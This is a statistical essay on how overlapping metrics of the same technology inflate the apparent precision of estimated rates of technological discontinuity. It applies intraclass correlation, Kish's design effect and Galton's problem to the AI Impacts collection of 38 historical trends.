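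### Which dimensions matter?

Two metrics of one technology can measure different facts. Nuclear weapons jumped in energy per weight but apparently not in value for money, and neither result is a reason to doubt the other. The example so far doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that a technology either jumped or didn't, and that its metrics are imperfect measurements of that one fact.

The best argument for counting metrics separately is that a technology can jump on one metric but not on another, and a forecaster may care about several. In the comments on Sempere's post, readers argued over whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was a discontinuity. One thought it was clearly continuous progress on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, because its developers had extended a known trend by spending more. Another replied that no single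 dimension settles the question, and that a jump on any "strategically significant" dimension counts. GPT-3 could have been continuous in perplexity and still have jumped in reasoning, common sense or writing code. This commenter didn't believe that it had, but thought discontinuities were easier to find than the discussion implied.

A third reader wanted to judge discontinuities by their effects on other people's decisions. This reader argued that one can make almost anything look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution, with enough hindsight and variables. Progress in large ships may have been smooth for their builders, but it would not have seemed smooth to the Aztecs.

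These arguments change the hypothesis to whether at least one important dimension will jump, which is what a forecaster worried about any such jump wants to know. Each dimension is a separate way for that to happen, but overlap still affects the probability. If five dimensions each have a 10% chance of a jump, the chance of at least one is 41% if they are independent, but only 10% if they always jump together. In this example, treating related metrics as independent could make a jump look up to about four times as likely as it is.

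The main argument against separate counting is that anyone can multiply metrics at will, a concern reflected in Grace's preference for counting events. Requiring metrics to be "strategically significant" helps somewhat, because it excludes the speed of a 150-character telegram once the list includes 140 characters. But the standard is loose, and people who already know which metrics jumped can easily find reasons why those were the important ones. It would be safer to choose the metrics before looking at the data, and to include only those where a jump would have its own consequences. Energy per weight and value for money would both qualify, since the first affects how much one aircraft can destroy and the second affects how many bombs a country can afford.

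Both sides are partly right because they are answering different questions. Counting metrics separately makes sense for a forecast about particular metrics, as long as the forecast allows for the correlation between them. But when estimating the share of technologies that ever jump, several metrics of one technology still count as one technology.

### A test for a second metric

To decide whether to count a second metric as separate evidence, a researcher can ask whether its result could have been different, given that the first metric jumped. It is best to ask this before looking at the second result.

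Two metrics are not separate evidence when their records could not have differed, because the second adds nothing to the estimate of the base rate. This was the case for the records for all structures and for freestanding structures before 1954, and for the passenger and payload records in 1919.

If one metric could have jumped without the other, the reason matters. The displacement of HMS *Warrior* could have looked ordinary, but mainly because the tonnage figure might have been misleading. A metric like this is good evidence about whether one technology jumped, but it improves an estimate of the base rate only by removing false positives. The two metrics for explosives can move separately, so the second deserves some weight of its own in a rate per metric. It should still get less weight than a metric from an unrelated technology, because the same invention made a jump possible in both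 explosives metrics.

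## How closely do metrics of the same technology move together?

The more often two metrics of one technology give the same result, the less weight the second one deserves. Statisticians measure this agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is how much more alike two members of one group are than two members of different groups. Here the groups are areas, such as ship size, and the members are trends. A value of 0 means that two trends from one area are no more alike than any other two, and a value of 1 means that trends from one area always agree. The design effect, which is the factor by which overlap multiplies the variance of an estimate, depends on this correlation.

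### The intraclass correlation for a yes-or-no outcome

Take the outcome to be whether a trend contains at least one large robust discontinuity, and let p be the share of trends that do. If trends were independent, two trends from one area would both contain one with probability p². The probability could be as high as p, if trends in an area always agreed. The intraclass correlation ρ is the actual excess over p² as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

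ρ = (P(both jump) − p²) ÷ (p − p²)

It follows that if one trend in an area jumped, the chance that another one did is p + ρ(1 − p).

Areas differ in size, so the usual estimate of ρ comes from an *analysis of variance*, which splits the variation in outcomes into a part between areas and a part within them. Suppose that k areas contain N trends, Y of which jumped, and that area i has nᵢ trends, yᵢ of which jumped. Then

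B = (Σ yᵢ²/nᵢ − Y²/N) ÷ (k − 1)

W = (Y − Σ yᵢ²/nᵢ) ÷ (N − k)

n₀ = (N − Σ nᵢ²/N) ÷ (k − 1)

estimate of ρ = (B − W) ÷ (B + (n₀ − 1) × W)

B is the variation between areas, W is the variation within them, and n₀ is a kind of average area size. An area whose trends all agree adds nothing to W. The estimate can be slightly negative if trends in the same area agree less often than expected by chance.

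### The value for the 38 historical trends

AI Impacts does not give an intraclass correlation, so the figures below are a new calculation from its counts for each area. They depend on whether the three Atlantic records are treated as one area or three.

| Quantity | Atlantic records as one area | Atlantic records as three areas |
|---|---|---|
| Areas (k) | 19 | 21 |
| Variation between areas (B) | 0.331 | 0.298 |
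| Variation within areas (W) | 0.118 | 0.132 |
| Average area size (n₀) | 1.96 | 1.78 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.48 | 0.41 |

When the metrics are grouped into 19 areas, the chance that a metric jumped is 32%, rising to 64% if another metric in the same area jumped. With 21 areas, it rises to 60%. The correlation is lower with 21 areas because the three Atlantic records, which all jumped, are placed in separate areas and no longer count as agreement within one area.

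Counting pairs gives a rough check on the first figure. The 19 areas contain 31 pairs of trends from the same area. In seven pairs both trends jumped, in 16 neither did, and in eight only one did. If trends were independent, only one trend would have jumped in about 13 pairs.

#### How uncertain is it?

The estimate is very uncertain because only ten of the 19 areas have more than one trend to compare. All the disagreement comes from ship size, structure height and explosives. Leaving out ship size raises the correlation to 0.65, while leaving out the Atlantic records lowers it to 0.34. A jackknife, which estimates the standard error by leaving out each area in turn, gives about 0.25, so two standard errors either side of 0.48 cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The data favour a substantial correlation but don't show whether it is moderate or strong.

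Single judgements also affect the correlation. If Grace had not counted the Pyramid of Djoser as robust, the correlation would be 0.59, because all four height trends would then agree. With a hyperbolic trend for ships, it would be 0.68. Both changes lower the share of trends with jumps but make the trends within each area agree more.

#### What the agreement consists of

In five of the seven pairs where both trends jumped, a single event caused both jumps. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of these pairs, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 Atlantic flight account for one each. The other two pairs compare the message record, which jumped because of telegraph cables, with the passenger record and with the payload record.

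Some of these trends are near-copies of each other, which raises the correlation. If we keep only one of the three height trends that jumped with the pyramid and one of the two Atlantic trends that jumped with the 1919 flight, the correlation falls from 0.48 to 0.37. Only two of the remaining pairs jumped together, so most of the remaining agreement is between smooth trends.

That agreement may be partly an artefact of limited data. The four syphilis trends account for six of the 16 smooth pairs, but AI Impacts investigated two of the four only briefly and was not confident about either. Without the syphilis trends, the correlation is 0.41.

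Trends in one area also tend to cover similar lengths of time. Three of the height trends go back about 12,000 years, while the figures for syphilis deaths and cases each cover less than a century. Longer records are more likely to contain a jump, so two long records will agree more often than a long one and a short one, even if progress on the two metrics is unrelated. The intraclass correlation includes this effect.

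The pattern is clearer when discontinuities of any kind are counted, with a correlation of 0.60 across 19 areas. In the six areas with three or more trends, either all the trends had a discontinuity (ships, heights and Atlantic crossings) or none did (syphilis, telecommunications and accelerators). In all four areas with exactly two trends, only one of the two had a discontinuity. Three of these pairs (books, cotton gins and explosives) consist of one measure of output or performance and one of price or cost.

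Ten areas are too few for a firm conclusion, but this split suggests that the correlation varies between pairs of metrics. Two measures of the same object's size will probably agree far more often than 0.48 implies, and performance and cost may agree less often.

### Databases with several metrics per technology

Researchers who study rates of technological improvement have larger datasets. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) examined 28 technological domains and found that performance in each fitted an exponential trend well. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017), which uses the later version of their data, counts 71 metrics across the 28 domains, or about two and a half each. Most of these metrics divide performance by dollar cost or another constraint, such as volume.

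The yearly rate of improvement within a domain was similar whichever constraint the researchers used, but it differed widely between domains. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) gives a range from 3% to 65% a year for 27 domains with the same 71 metrics. Performance therefore takes about 23 years to double in the slowest domain and little more than one year in the fastest. The intraclass correlation for growth rates is probably high, though "similar" is too vague to calculate it from.

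Some of the similarity comes from how the metrics are defined. Energy stored per dollar and energy stored per litre have the same numerator, so their growth rates differ only by the rate at which the price of a litre of battery changes. If that price is steady, the two metrics must improve at the same pace. Comparing energy per dollar with the number of times a battery can be recharged would be a stronger test of whether metrics move together, because they have no quantity in common.

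*Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* also describes a theory of why domains improve at different rates. In this theory, a domain's rate depends on the growth in the number of operating ideas, which is the same for every domain, and on the domain's own parameters for scaling and interactions. Metrics of one technology would then have similar rates because they depend on the same parameters. The theory also implies a weaker link between all technologies, since a change in the supply of ideas would affect every domain.

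Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (2008), grouped technologies by what they do. They had first applied this approach to information technology, with categories for storing, transporting and transforming information, and then extended it to energy. A trend for a function can continue through several inventions, so a device that replaces an older one is another point on the same trend.

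*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) reanalysed Koh and Magee's six information-technology trends as sequences of world records. Koh and Magee had treated all six as roughly exponential, but the reanalysis found that all six were growing faster than exponentially. A forecaster counting jumps who assumed steady exponential growth might therefore find progress ahead of schedule on all six metrics because of that one mistaken assumption. The same kind of mistake could explain agreement between the Royal Navy's tonnage and displacement.

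The more recent *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) covers many more technologies, but it can't test whether two metrics of one domain agree, because it models each domain with one performance metric and one rate. It uses patent data to predict these rates, which can show how domains differ. MIT News reported that the predictions run from 2% to 216% a year, with more than 80% of technologies below 25%.

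### Why similar growth rates do not imply shared jumps

Two metrics can grow at the same average rate and still jump at different times, or one can jump while the other never does. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a model that separates the two questions. If yₜ is the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the steady yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. Two metrics have similar growth rates in the long run if their values of μ are close. They jump together if their shocks are large in the same year, and μ contains no information about that.

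Suppose one metric improves by 5% a year for 40 years. Another improves by 1% a year over the same period, except for one year in the middle, when it jumps to 4.8 times its previous value. Both end at about seven times their starting values, so both have grown by an average of 5% a year, but only the second has a discontinuity, of about 156 years.

A good exponential fit would not rule out the leap either. An exponential curve fitted to the second metric would explain about 80% of the variation in its logarithm, close to the 79% that *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* reports for the power of piston engines per dollar between 1896 and 1971. There is no reason to think that piston engines had such a leap, but the comparison shows that a study designed to measure average growth could miss a large discontinuity.

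Metrics can also jump together even when one grows much more than the other. The speed records for carrying payloads and passengers across the Atlantic share five discontinuities, although by 1973 the payload record was nearly ten times faster than the passenger record.

A researcher could test whether jumps coincide by subtracting each metric's expected yearly change from its actual change and comparing the remainders year by year. The 71 metrics in the Magee collection might be suitable where two series cover the same years. Until someone does this, the metrics' similar growth rates only weakly support the correlation of 0.48, because a common cause of steady improvement may or may not also cause common jumps.

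### Why record series can coincide exactly

A record series lists the best value so far among some set of objects, so two records are equal while the same object holds both. The height records for all structures and for freestanding structures were equal for this reason until 1954.

For such a period, the correlation between jumps is exactly 1 because of the definitions, not because of how technologies develop. It would be a mistake to average it with the correlation between, say, energy per weight and cost-effectiveness and treat the result as typical for two metrics of one technology.

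Records also go unbroken for long periods. Nobody broke the all-time height record between 1311 and 1884, so a year-by-year comparison of two height records would show no change in either for more than five centuries. Most of this agreement would reflect how rarely anyone breaks a height record. Comparing the records only at dates when at least one rose would be more informative, though it would leave far fewer observations.

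### Do different technologies move together?

The calculation for the 38 trends assumes that different areas are independent, as large studies of technology costs generally do. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six forecasting rules on 62 datasets by forecasting costs as if from various past dates and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Its statistical model allows errors within a dataset to be correlated over time, but sets the correlation between datasets to zero.

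They included all the data they could find that met a few basic conditions, and argued that many independent datasets would help make any biases random rather than systematic. This is reasonable if the datasets are independent, but an error or a price shock that affects many of them will not average out. They also note that no single number captures a technology's performance, since a computer has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a cost. Their study uses only unit cost.

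Still, one of the study's results suggests that some costs are consistently much easier to predict than others. Forecasting error varied between datasets by about as much as the average error, and by roughly ten times the difference between the forecasting rules. But the study has only one metric for nearly every technology, so it can't show whether predictability depends on the technology or on the metric.

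Farmer and Lafond used much of the same database and took more care over duplicates. When two datasets covered the same technology, they kept one based on the quality and length of the data. This left 66 technologies, 53 of which had costs that fell by a statistically significant amount. But several apparent near-duplicates remained, including two series for low-density polyethylene, two for aluminium and two for magnesium.

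These pairs give a small test of whether metrics of the same technology move together. The two polyethylene costs fell by about 10% and 8% a year, and both aluminium costs fell by about 2%. One magnesium cost fell by about 4% a year, while the other showed no significant fall, so Farmer and Lafond dropped it from their main analysis. The magnesium series cover 40 and 19 years, and their trends may differ because the periods do. Even so, a yes-or-no test can give different results for two records with almost the same name.

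Less obvious links probably matter more. Of the 53 improving technologies, 39 are chemicals, and some of these are ingredients of others. Manufacturers make polystyrene from styrene and PVC from vinyl chloride, so a rise in the ingredient's cost is likely to affect the product's cost. Much of the chemical data also comes from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. That data therefore ends just before the 1973 oil crisis, which would probably have raised many of these costs at once.

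Farmer and Lafond discuss one such link, between hard drives and transistors. They call the exponential improvement in hard drive performance an independent fact, because it depends on different physics from transistor density. But they add that computing's need for storage couples the two technologies tightly. In their data, the costs of transistors, computer memory and hard drives all fell by roughly 45% to 60% a year on a logarithmic scale, far faster than the costs of almost everything else.

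Their statistical tests simulate each technology separately, with its own trend and volatility. They also assume independence when they estimate the chance that solar panels will become cheaper than a rival technology. If the yearly shocks to the two costs are independent and have standard deviations K₁ and K₂, the variance of the shock to the gap between the costs is K₁² + K₂². If the shocks have a correlation of r, the variance is K₁² + K₂² − 2rK₁K₂. For two equally volatile technologies, a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. A shock that raises both costs does little to change which is cheaper, so a positive correlation makes the comparison more predictable.

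To check their choice of data, Farmer and Lafond repeatedly removed a random half of the technologies, and the pattern of errors hardly changed. A few unusual technologies are therefore unlikely to have driven their findings. The check is a weaker test for dependence between technologies, because a random half of the list would still consist mostly of chemicals. Leaving out whole groups, such as all the plastics, would be a better test.

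A second forecasting rule doesn't supply independent evidence about the same cost either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which it falls as cumulative production rises. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules' forecasts were off in the same direction and by a similar amount. The likely reason, which Nagy and colleagues had already found, is that production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two laws predict the same fall in cost. A jump that shows up under both rules is therefore hardly better established than a jump that shows up under one.

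## What does overlap do to an estimated rate and its margin of error?

Copying each of the 38 AI Impacts trends exactly would give 76 trends, 24 of them with a large robust discontinuity, so the rate would still be 32%. But the usual formula for the margin of error would count each copy as a new trend, so the 95% interval would narrow from 17–46% to 21–42%, even though the copies add no information about technology.

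Overlap can make an estimate look more precise than it is without changing the estimate. It can also bias the estimate, making it wrong on average, if technologies that jumped have more trends in the collection than technologies that didn't. Studying more technologies in the same way narrows the margin of error but doesn't reduce the bias.

The usual measure of chance error is the *variance*, the average squared distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

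### The variance of a share when trends come in groups

Each trend gets a score of 1 if it has a large robust discontinuity and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the probability of a 1. The variance of one score is p(1 − p). For N independent trends the variances add, so the share of trends with such a discontinuity has a variance of p(1 − p) ÷ N.

Now suppose that the trends come in groups of m, one group for each technology, and that any two trends in a group have a correlation of r. The variance of a group's total score then includes an extra term of r × p(1 − p) for each trend paired with each of the others. There are m(m − 1) such terms, so the variance of the total is

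m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the groups are independent of each other, their variances add. Dividing the total score by N to get a share divides the variance by N², which leaves

variance of the share = [p(1 − p) ÷ N] × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The second bracket is the design effect. The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term in 1965, for surveys that reduce travel by interviewing several people in each of a few small areas. Neighbours often give similar answers, so a thousand such interviews are less informative than a thousand with people from all over the country. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1976) defines the design effect as the actual variance divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. Maurice Kendall's foreword to the study derives the formula in much the same way.

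Dividing the number of trends by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a researcher studies ten technologies, with four metrics for each and a correlation of 0.5 between metrics of the same technology. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 40 trends carry as much information as 16 independent ones. If 12 of the 40 jumped, a researcher who ignored the overlap would report a rate of 30% with an interval from 16% to 44%. The correct interval, from 8% to 52%, is about 1.6 times as wide because the width grows with the square root of the design effect.

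Even a weak correlation can have a large effect if the groups are big enough. Kendall expects correlations in surveys to be between 0 and 0.2 in practice, well below the 0.48 for the AI Impacts trends. But Kish and colleagues give an example with 50 people per group and a correlation of 0.10, where the design effect is 5.9.

### How much can one technology count for?

By the same formula, m metrics of one technology are worth m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r] independent trends. As m grows, this approaches 1/r but never reaches it:

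| Metrics of one technology | Worth if r = 0.2 | Worth if r = 0.5 | Worth if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The ceiling exists because the variance of one technology's average score is p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/m]. Adding metrics shrinks (1 − r)/m, the part specific to each metric, but doesn't change r, the part they share. At the estimated correlation of 0.48, a technology can count for at most about 2.1 trends, however many metrics it has.

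*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the same problem for sources that all estimate one quantity with correlated errors. It finds that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on precision "tend to be remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reaches a similar conclusion about experts, although in some cases it gives only bounds on the equivalent number of independent experts.

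*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) attributes such correlations partly to the information that experts share. It restates Clemen and Winkler's formula, which is the same as the one for metrics, and describes an experiment in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell each year. Each had the same five pieces of information, and the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. By the formula, the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters, and adding a thousand more forecasters with the same average correlation would not have raised this above 1.7.

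The comparison with experts is limited, because one perfect forecaster would have been enough to settle how many pages *Time* would sell, while a perfect record of one technology would still be only one case in an estimate of how often technologies jump. A more precise base rate therefore mostly requires more technologies. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 technologies with one metric each provide as much information as 40 independent trends. So do 25 technologies with four metrics each, but that means collecting 100 trends. Ten technologies could provide no more information than 20 independent trends, however many metrics each had.

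### The margin of error for the 32% figure

The AI Impacts areas contain between one and four trends each, so the formula for equal groups doesn't quite apply. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, derive a version for unequal groups. They assume that all observations have the same variance, that any two in the same group have the same correlation, and that different groups are uncorrelated. If every trend also has the same weight, their result is

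design effect = 1 + (Σm² ÷ Σm − 1) × r

where m is the number of trends in an area and the sums run over all areas. The ratio Σm² ÷ Σm is the average size of the area that a trend belongs to. It is larger than the plain average of two trends per area, because more of the trends are in the larger areas.

If the Atlantic records count as one area, the collection has three areas with four trends, three with three, four with two and nine with one. Therefore

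Σm² = 3 × 16 + 3 × 9 + 4 × 4 + 9 × 1 = 100

and 100 ÷ 38 = 2.63. With a correlation of 0.48, the design effect is 1 + 1.63 × 0.48 = 1.78, and the effective sample size is 38 ÷ 1.78, or about 21. The standard error of the 32% figure rises from 7.5 to 10.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 17–46% to 12–51%.

The correlation is itself very uncertain, but this matters less than one might expect:

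| Correlation within areas | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 38 | 17–46% |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 27 | 14–49% |
| 0.48 | 1.78 | 21 | 12–51% |
| 0.75 | 2.22 | 17 | 10–54% |
| 1 | 2.63 | 14 | 8–56% |

Treating the Atlantic records as three areas, with the lower correlation of 0.41, gives an interval of 13–50%. All of these intervals are approximate, because 1.96 standard errors is only a rough guide with so few areas. They also don't account for the fact that AI Impacts searched for likely jumps rather than drawing areas at random.

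#### Smooth trends and near-copies

The four smooth syphilis trends contribute as much to the design effect as the four height trends, because the formula depends only on the number of trends in an area and the correlation. If AI Impacts had used a single syphilis trend, the collection would have had 35 trends and an effective sample size of 20.8. The other three syphilis trends raised the effective sample size by only 0.5, to 21.3.

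Extra metrics can reduce the effective sample size. Suppose AI Impacts had added ten more metrics for messages of slightly different lengths, so that 13 of 48 trends were about crossing the Atlantic. At a correlation of 0.48, the design effect would rise to 3.1 and the effective sample size would fall from 21 to 15. The true correlation between near-copies would be close to 1, which would make the loss greater. The simple share of trends would give one area more than a quarter of the total weight, so the estimate would depend heavily on whether that area happened to jump.

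#### Other rates from the same collection

The design effect differs by outcome. For discontinuities of any kind, the correlation is higher, at 0.60, which gives a design effect of 2.0. AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity in 53% of trends, and this design effect widens the interval for that figure from 37–69% to 30–75%.

The design effect depends strongly on group size, so the figure of 1.78 may not hold for a collection with groups of different sizes. For this reason, Kish and colleagues recommend carrying over the correlation instead. The Magee collection has 71 metrics in 28 domains. If the domains were equal in size and the correlation between jumps were again 0.48, the design effect would be 1.74, and the 71 metrics would carry about as much information as 41 independent trends. But nobody has measured that correlation in the Magee data.

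Overlap also weakens comparisons within a collection. AI Impacts classifies 16 of its metrics as "product features", meaning desirable characteristics that fall well short of a product's whole purpose, such as the size of the largest ships. Of these, 11 (69%) had a large discontinuity, robust or not, compared with 4 of the other 22 (18%). But the 11 trends come from only five areas, and nine of them are about ship size, structure height or crossing the Atlantic, so the evidence that progress in features is unusually jumpy is closer to five cases than to 11. The pattern could still be real, since someone might plausibly build an enormous ship without making shipping much cheaper.

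### When overlap biases the rate itself

Suppose that 20% of technologies jump, and that either all of a technology's metrics show a jump or none do. Researchers find four metrics for each technology that jumped, but only two for each that didn't. Out of 100 technologies, the 20 that jumped provide 80 trends and the other 80 provide 160, so 80 of the 240 trends (33%) have a jump. With 10,000 technologies, the figure would still be 33%, and the interval around it would be narrow enough to exclude the true rate of 20%.

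In general, if the rate for a technology is the share of its metrics that jumped, then

share of trends with a jump = average rate per technology + (covariance of number of metrics and rate ÷ average number of metrics)

The covariance is positive if technologies with more metrics tend to have higher rates. In the example, the covariance is 0.32 and the average number of metrics is 2.4. Dividing the first by the second gives the extra 13 percentage points. If the covariance is zero, unequal numbers of metrics cause no bias, but they still widen the margin of error.

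The covariance might be positive because a researcher who finds a jump has a reason to look for a second metric to check it, as AI Impacts did with the displacement of HMS *Warrior*. People may also keep more kinds of records about spectacular things, such as huge ships and towers, and jumps may be most common among these. But the AI Impacts rule against near-duplicates of metrics already known to jump would tend to make the covariance negative. If researchers in the example had found only one metric for each technology that jumped, but still two for each of the others, the share would have been 11%.

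In the AI Impacts collection, the seven areas with at least one large robust discontinuity average 2.3 trends, while the other twelve average 1.8. This difference overstates the bias, because an area with more trends has more chances to contain a jump. The formula gives a bias of only about one percentage point, since weighting each area equally would lower the 32% to about 30%. For this figure, false precision is a much larger problem than bias. The bias is small partly by luck, because enough near-copies of a single metric could have moved the share far in either direction.

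Overlap biases the estimate only when it is used as a rate for technologies. For a new metric chosen the way AI Impacts chose its metrics, the share of trends with discontinuities may be the right figure, though it would be hard to know whether the choice was similar.

### Why "at least one jump per area" rises with the number of metrics

A researcher might try to avoid these problems by counting each area once and scoring it as a jump if any of its metrics jumped. Duplicates could then no longer add cases. However, an extra metric can turn a smooth area into one with a jump but never the reverse, so the rate tends to rise as researchers examine more metrics.

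Explosives count as an area with a jump because AI Impacts measured energy per weight. They would have counted as smooth if it had measured only cost-effectiveness. For guns, AI Impacts examined only the rate of fire and found that breech-loading rifles were not a discontinuity, but it says they might have been one on a related metric. The two areas may therefore be scored differently partly because of how many metrics the researchers tried.

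If each metric has a probability p of a jump and two metrics have a correlation of r, the chance that at least one of them jumps is p + (1 − r) × p(1 − p). With p at 32% and r at 0.48, this is 43%. For more than two metrics, the answer depends on how the whole group behaves together. One simple assumption is that all the metrics in an area share a single result with probability r, and otherwise jump or stay smooth independently. The chance of at least one jump among m metrics is then

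r × p + (1 − r) × [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ]

| Metrics examined | Independent (r = 0) | r = 0.48 | Always agree (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 54% | 43% | 32% |
| 4 | 79% | 56% | 32% |
| 10 | 98% | 66% | 32% |

So the rule is harmless only when metrics always agree, and then one metric per area is enough. If metrics disagree to a realistic degree, a researcher could roughly double the apparent rate by examining ten per area instead of one, even though the technologies developed in the same way.

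The AI Impacts data are consistent with this, but they cover too few areas to show much by themselves. Three of the six areas with three or four metrics had at least one large robust discontinuity, compared with four of the thirteen areas with one or two metrics.

Some of the increase may also be false alarms. If a smooth technology has a 5% chance of showing a false jump on any one metric, and the errors are independent, it has a 19% chance of showing at least one across four metrics and a 40% chance across ten. An area scored this way would look more prone to jumps the more carefully someone studied it.

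Longer records have a similar effect. AI Impacts notes that it investigated some trends over fairly limited periods, so those trends may contain discontinuities it didn't find. Rates per area are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers examined similar numbers of metrics over similar periods.

### Counting jumps when one event causes several

A rate per year is usually calculated from the number of jumps rather than the share of trends with one. If jumps occurred independently and at a constant average rate, the count would follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the variance equals the average. The count of 14 large robust discontinuities would then have a variance of about 14 and a standard error of 3.7.

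But the events are what occur separately, and some of them hit several trends at once. Seven of the ten events each produced one large robust discontinuity. The *Great Eastern* and the 1919 Atlantic flight produced two each, and the Pyramid of Djoser produced three. Suppose that the numbers of events hitting one, two and three trends are K₁, K₂ and K₃, and that each follows its own Poisson distribution. The total number of discontinuities is

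K₁ + 2K₂ + 3K₃

Doubling a quantity multiplies its variance by four, and tripling it multiplies the variance by nine. Using the observed numbers of events as estimates of their averages, the variance of the total is

7 + 4 × 2 + 9 × 1 = 24

The standard error is therefore 4.9 instead of 3.7, and a rough 95% interval for the count is from 4 to 24 instead of from 7 to 21. The same calculation for the other types of discontinuity gives similar increases:

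| Type of discontinuity | Count | Events | Variance if all were independent | Variance with shared events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 63 | 88 | 154 |
| Large | 39 | 29 | 39 | 65 |
| Robust | 20 | 15 | 20 | 32 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

The variance of the count rises by 60% to 75% in each case, close to the 78% rise for the share of trends. But smooth duplicates affect only the 78% figure, because the variance of the count depends just on events that caused jumps.

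The 14 discontinuities are slightly less informative than the ten events behind them. The standard error of the count of events is the square root of ten, or 3.2, which is 32% of the count. For discontinuities, the standard error is 4.9, which is 35% of the count. Counting discontinuities gives the Pyramid of Djoser three times as much influence as the R-7 missile, and this extra dependence on one event makes the total noisier. Treating the 14 discontinuities as independent would give a standard error of only 27%.

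Even a variance of 24 may be too low, because it assumes the events don't influence each other. If one breakthrough makes another more likely, or if some periods are unusually good for ambitious projects, events will cluster and their number will vary more than a Poisson distribution implies.

The calculation also assumes that the list of events is correct. Grace thought corrections were possible, and their effect would depend on which events they removed or added. Removing the superconductor that produced a 140-year discontinuity in 1987 would lower the figure from 14 to 13, while removing the Pyramid of Djoser would lower it to 11.

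## Which methods correct for overlap, and what do they do to the numbers?

Most corrections for overlap leave the rate in the AI Impacts collection close to 32% but widen its margin of error by about 40%. Some also change the rate, mainly because they estimate something other than the share of trends that jumped. (In this section, a trend or area "jumped" if it had a large robust discontinuity.) The corrected figures below are new calculations from the published counts for each area, and they do not account for how the researchers chose the trends.

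| Method | Quantity it estimates | Atlantic as one area (19 areas) | Atlantic as three areas (21 areas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Share of trends that jumped | 32% (17–46%) | 32% (17–46%) |
| Cluster-robust errors | Share of trends that jumped | 32% (9–54%) | 32% (12–51%) |
| Equal weight for each area | Average rate across areas | 30% (10–51%) | 37% (16–58%) |
| Multilevel model | Average rate across areas | 30% (12–49%) | 34% (16–52%) |
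| Any jump in the area | Share of areas with at least one jump | 37% (15–59%) | 43% (22–64%) |

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists met the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. In 1888, Edward Tylor presented a paper comparing marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures. He argued that institutions shift from the mother's line to the father's as societies become more complex. Francis Galton objected that two cultures might share a custom because one had borrowed it from the other or because both had inherited it from a common ancestor, in which case they would not be separate tests of Tylor's theory. Raoul Naroll later named this *Galton's problem* and proposed the first statistical solutions.

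Technologies also build on one another and on their predecessors. For example, the aircraft that crossed the Atlantic in 1919 was a modified bomber, so the passenger record depended on military aviation. The corrections anthropologists developed therefore have close equivalents for technologies.

One method is to select cases that are only distantly related. George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into roughly 200 groups of closely related cultures, and he and Douglas White drew a standard sample of 186 cultures from these groups. Some dependence remained because the sample still contained patches of three to ten similar societies, depending on the trait. Under a crude rule, the effective sample size is the sample size divided by the square root of the patch size, which is about 107 for patches of three and 59 for patches of ten. The design effect gives the same results if the correlation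 within a patch is 0.37 for patches of three and 0.24 for patches of ten.

Another correction keeps all the societies but models their links. Researchers build a table W of how closely each pair is related, by distance or language for example, and fit

y = ρWy + Xβ + e

where y is the outcome, Wy is the average outcome among each society's relatives, and X contains the causes of interest. Ordinary regression does not work here because each society's outcome appears on both sides, so they use other methods, such as maximum likelihood. The correction does not always weaken a finding. In one sample of 60 societies, standard tests found no support for a theory about gambling, while a model with such links found that socioeconomic differences had a significant effect.

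W could record which technologies share components or inventors. But the estimate of ρ would be very poor, because there are only 38 trends and no agreed measure of how closely two technologies are related.

In 1994, Ruth Mace and Mark Pagel proposed a third approach, borrowed from evolutionary biology. It places cultures on a family tree and counts each separate time a custom changed. If ten related cultures inherited a custom from one ancestor, the method counts one change.

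### Counting events

Counting events applies the same idea to inventions and reduces the collection's 14 large robust discontinuities to ten events. If the events are independent, an exact 95% Poisson interval for their expected number is about 5 to 18.

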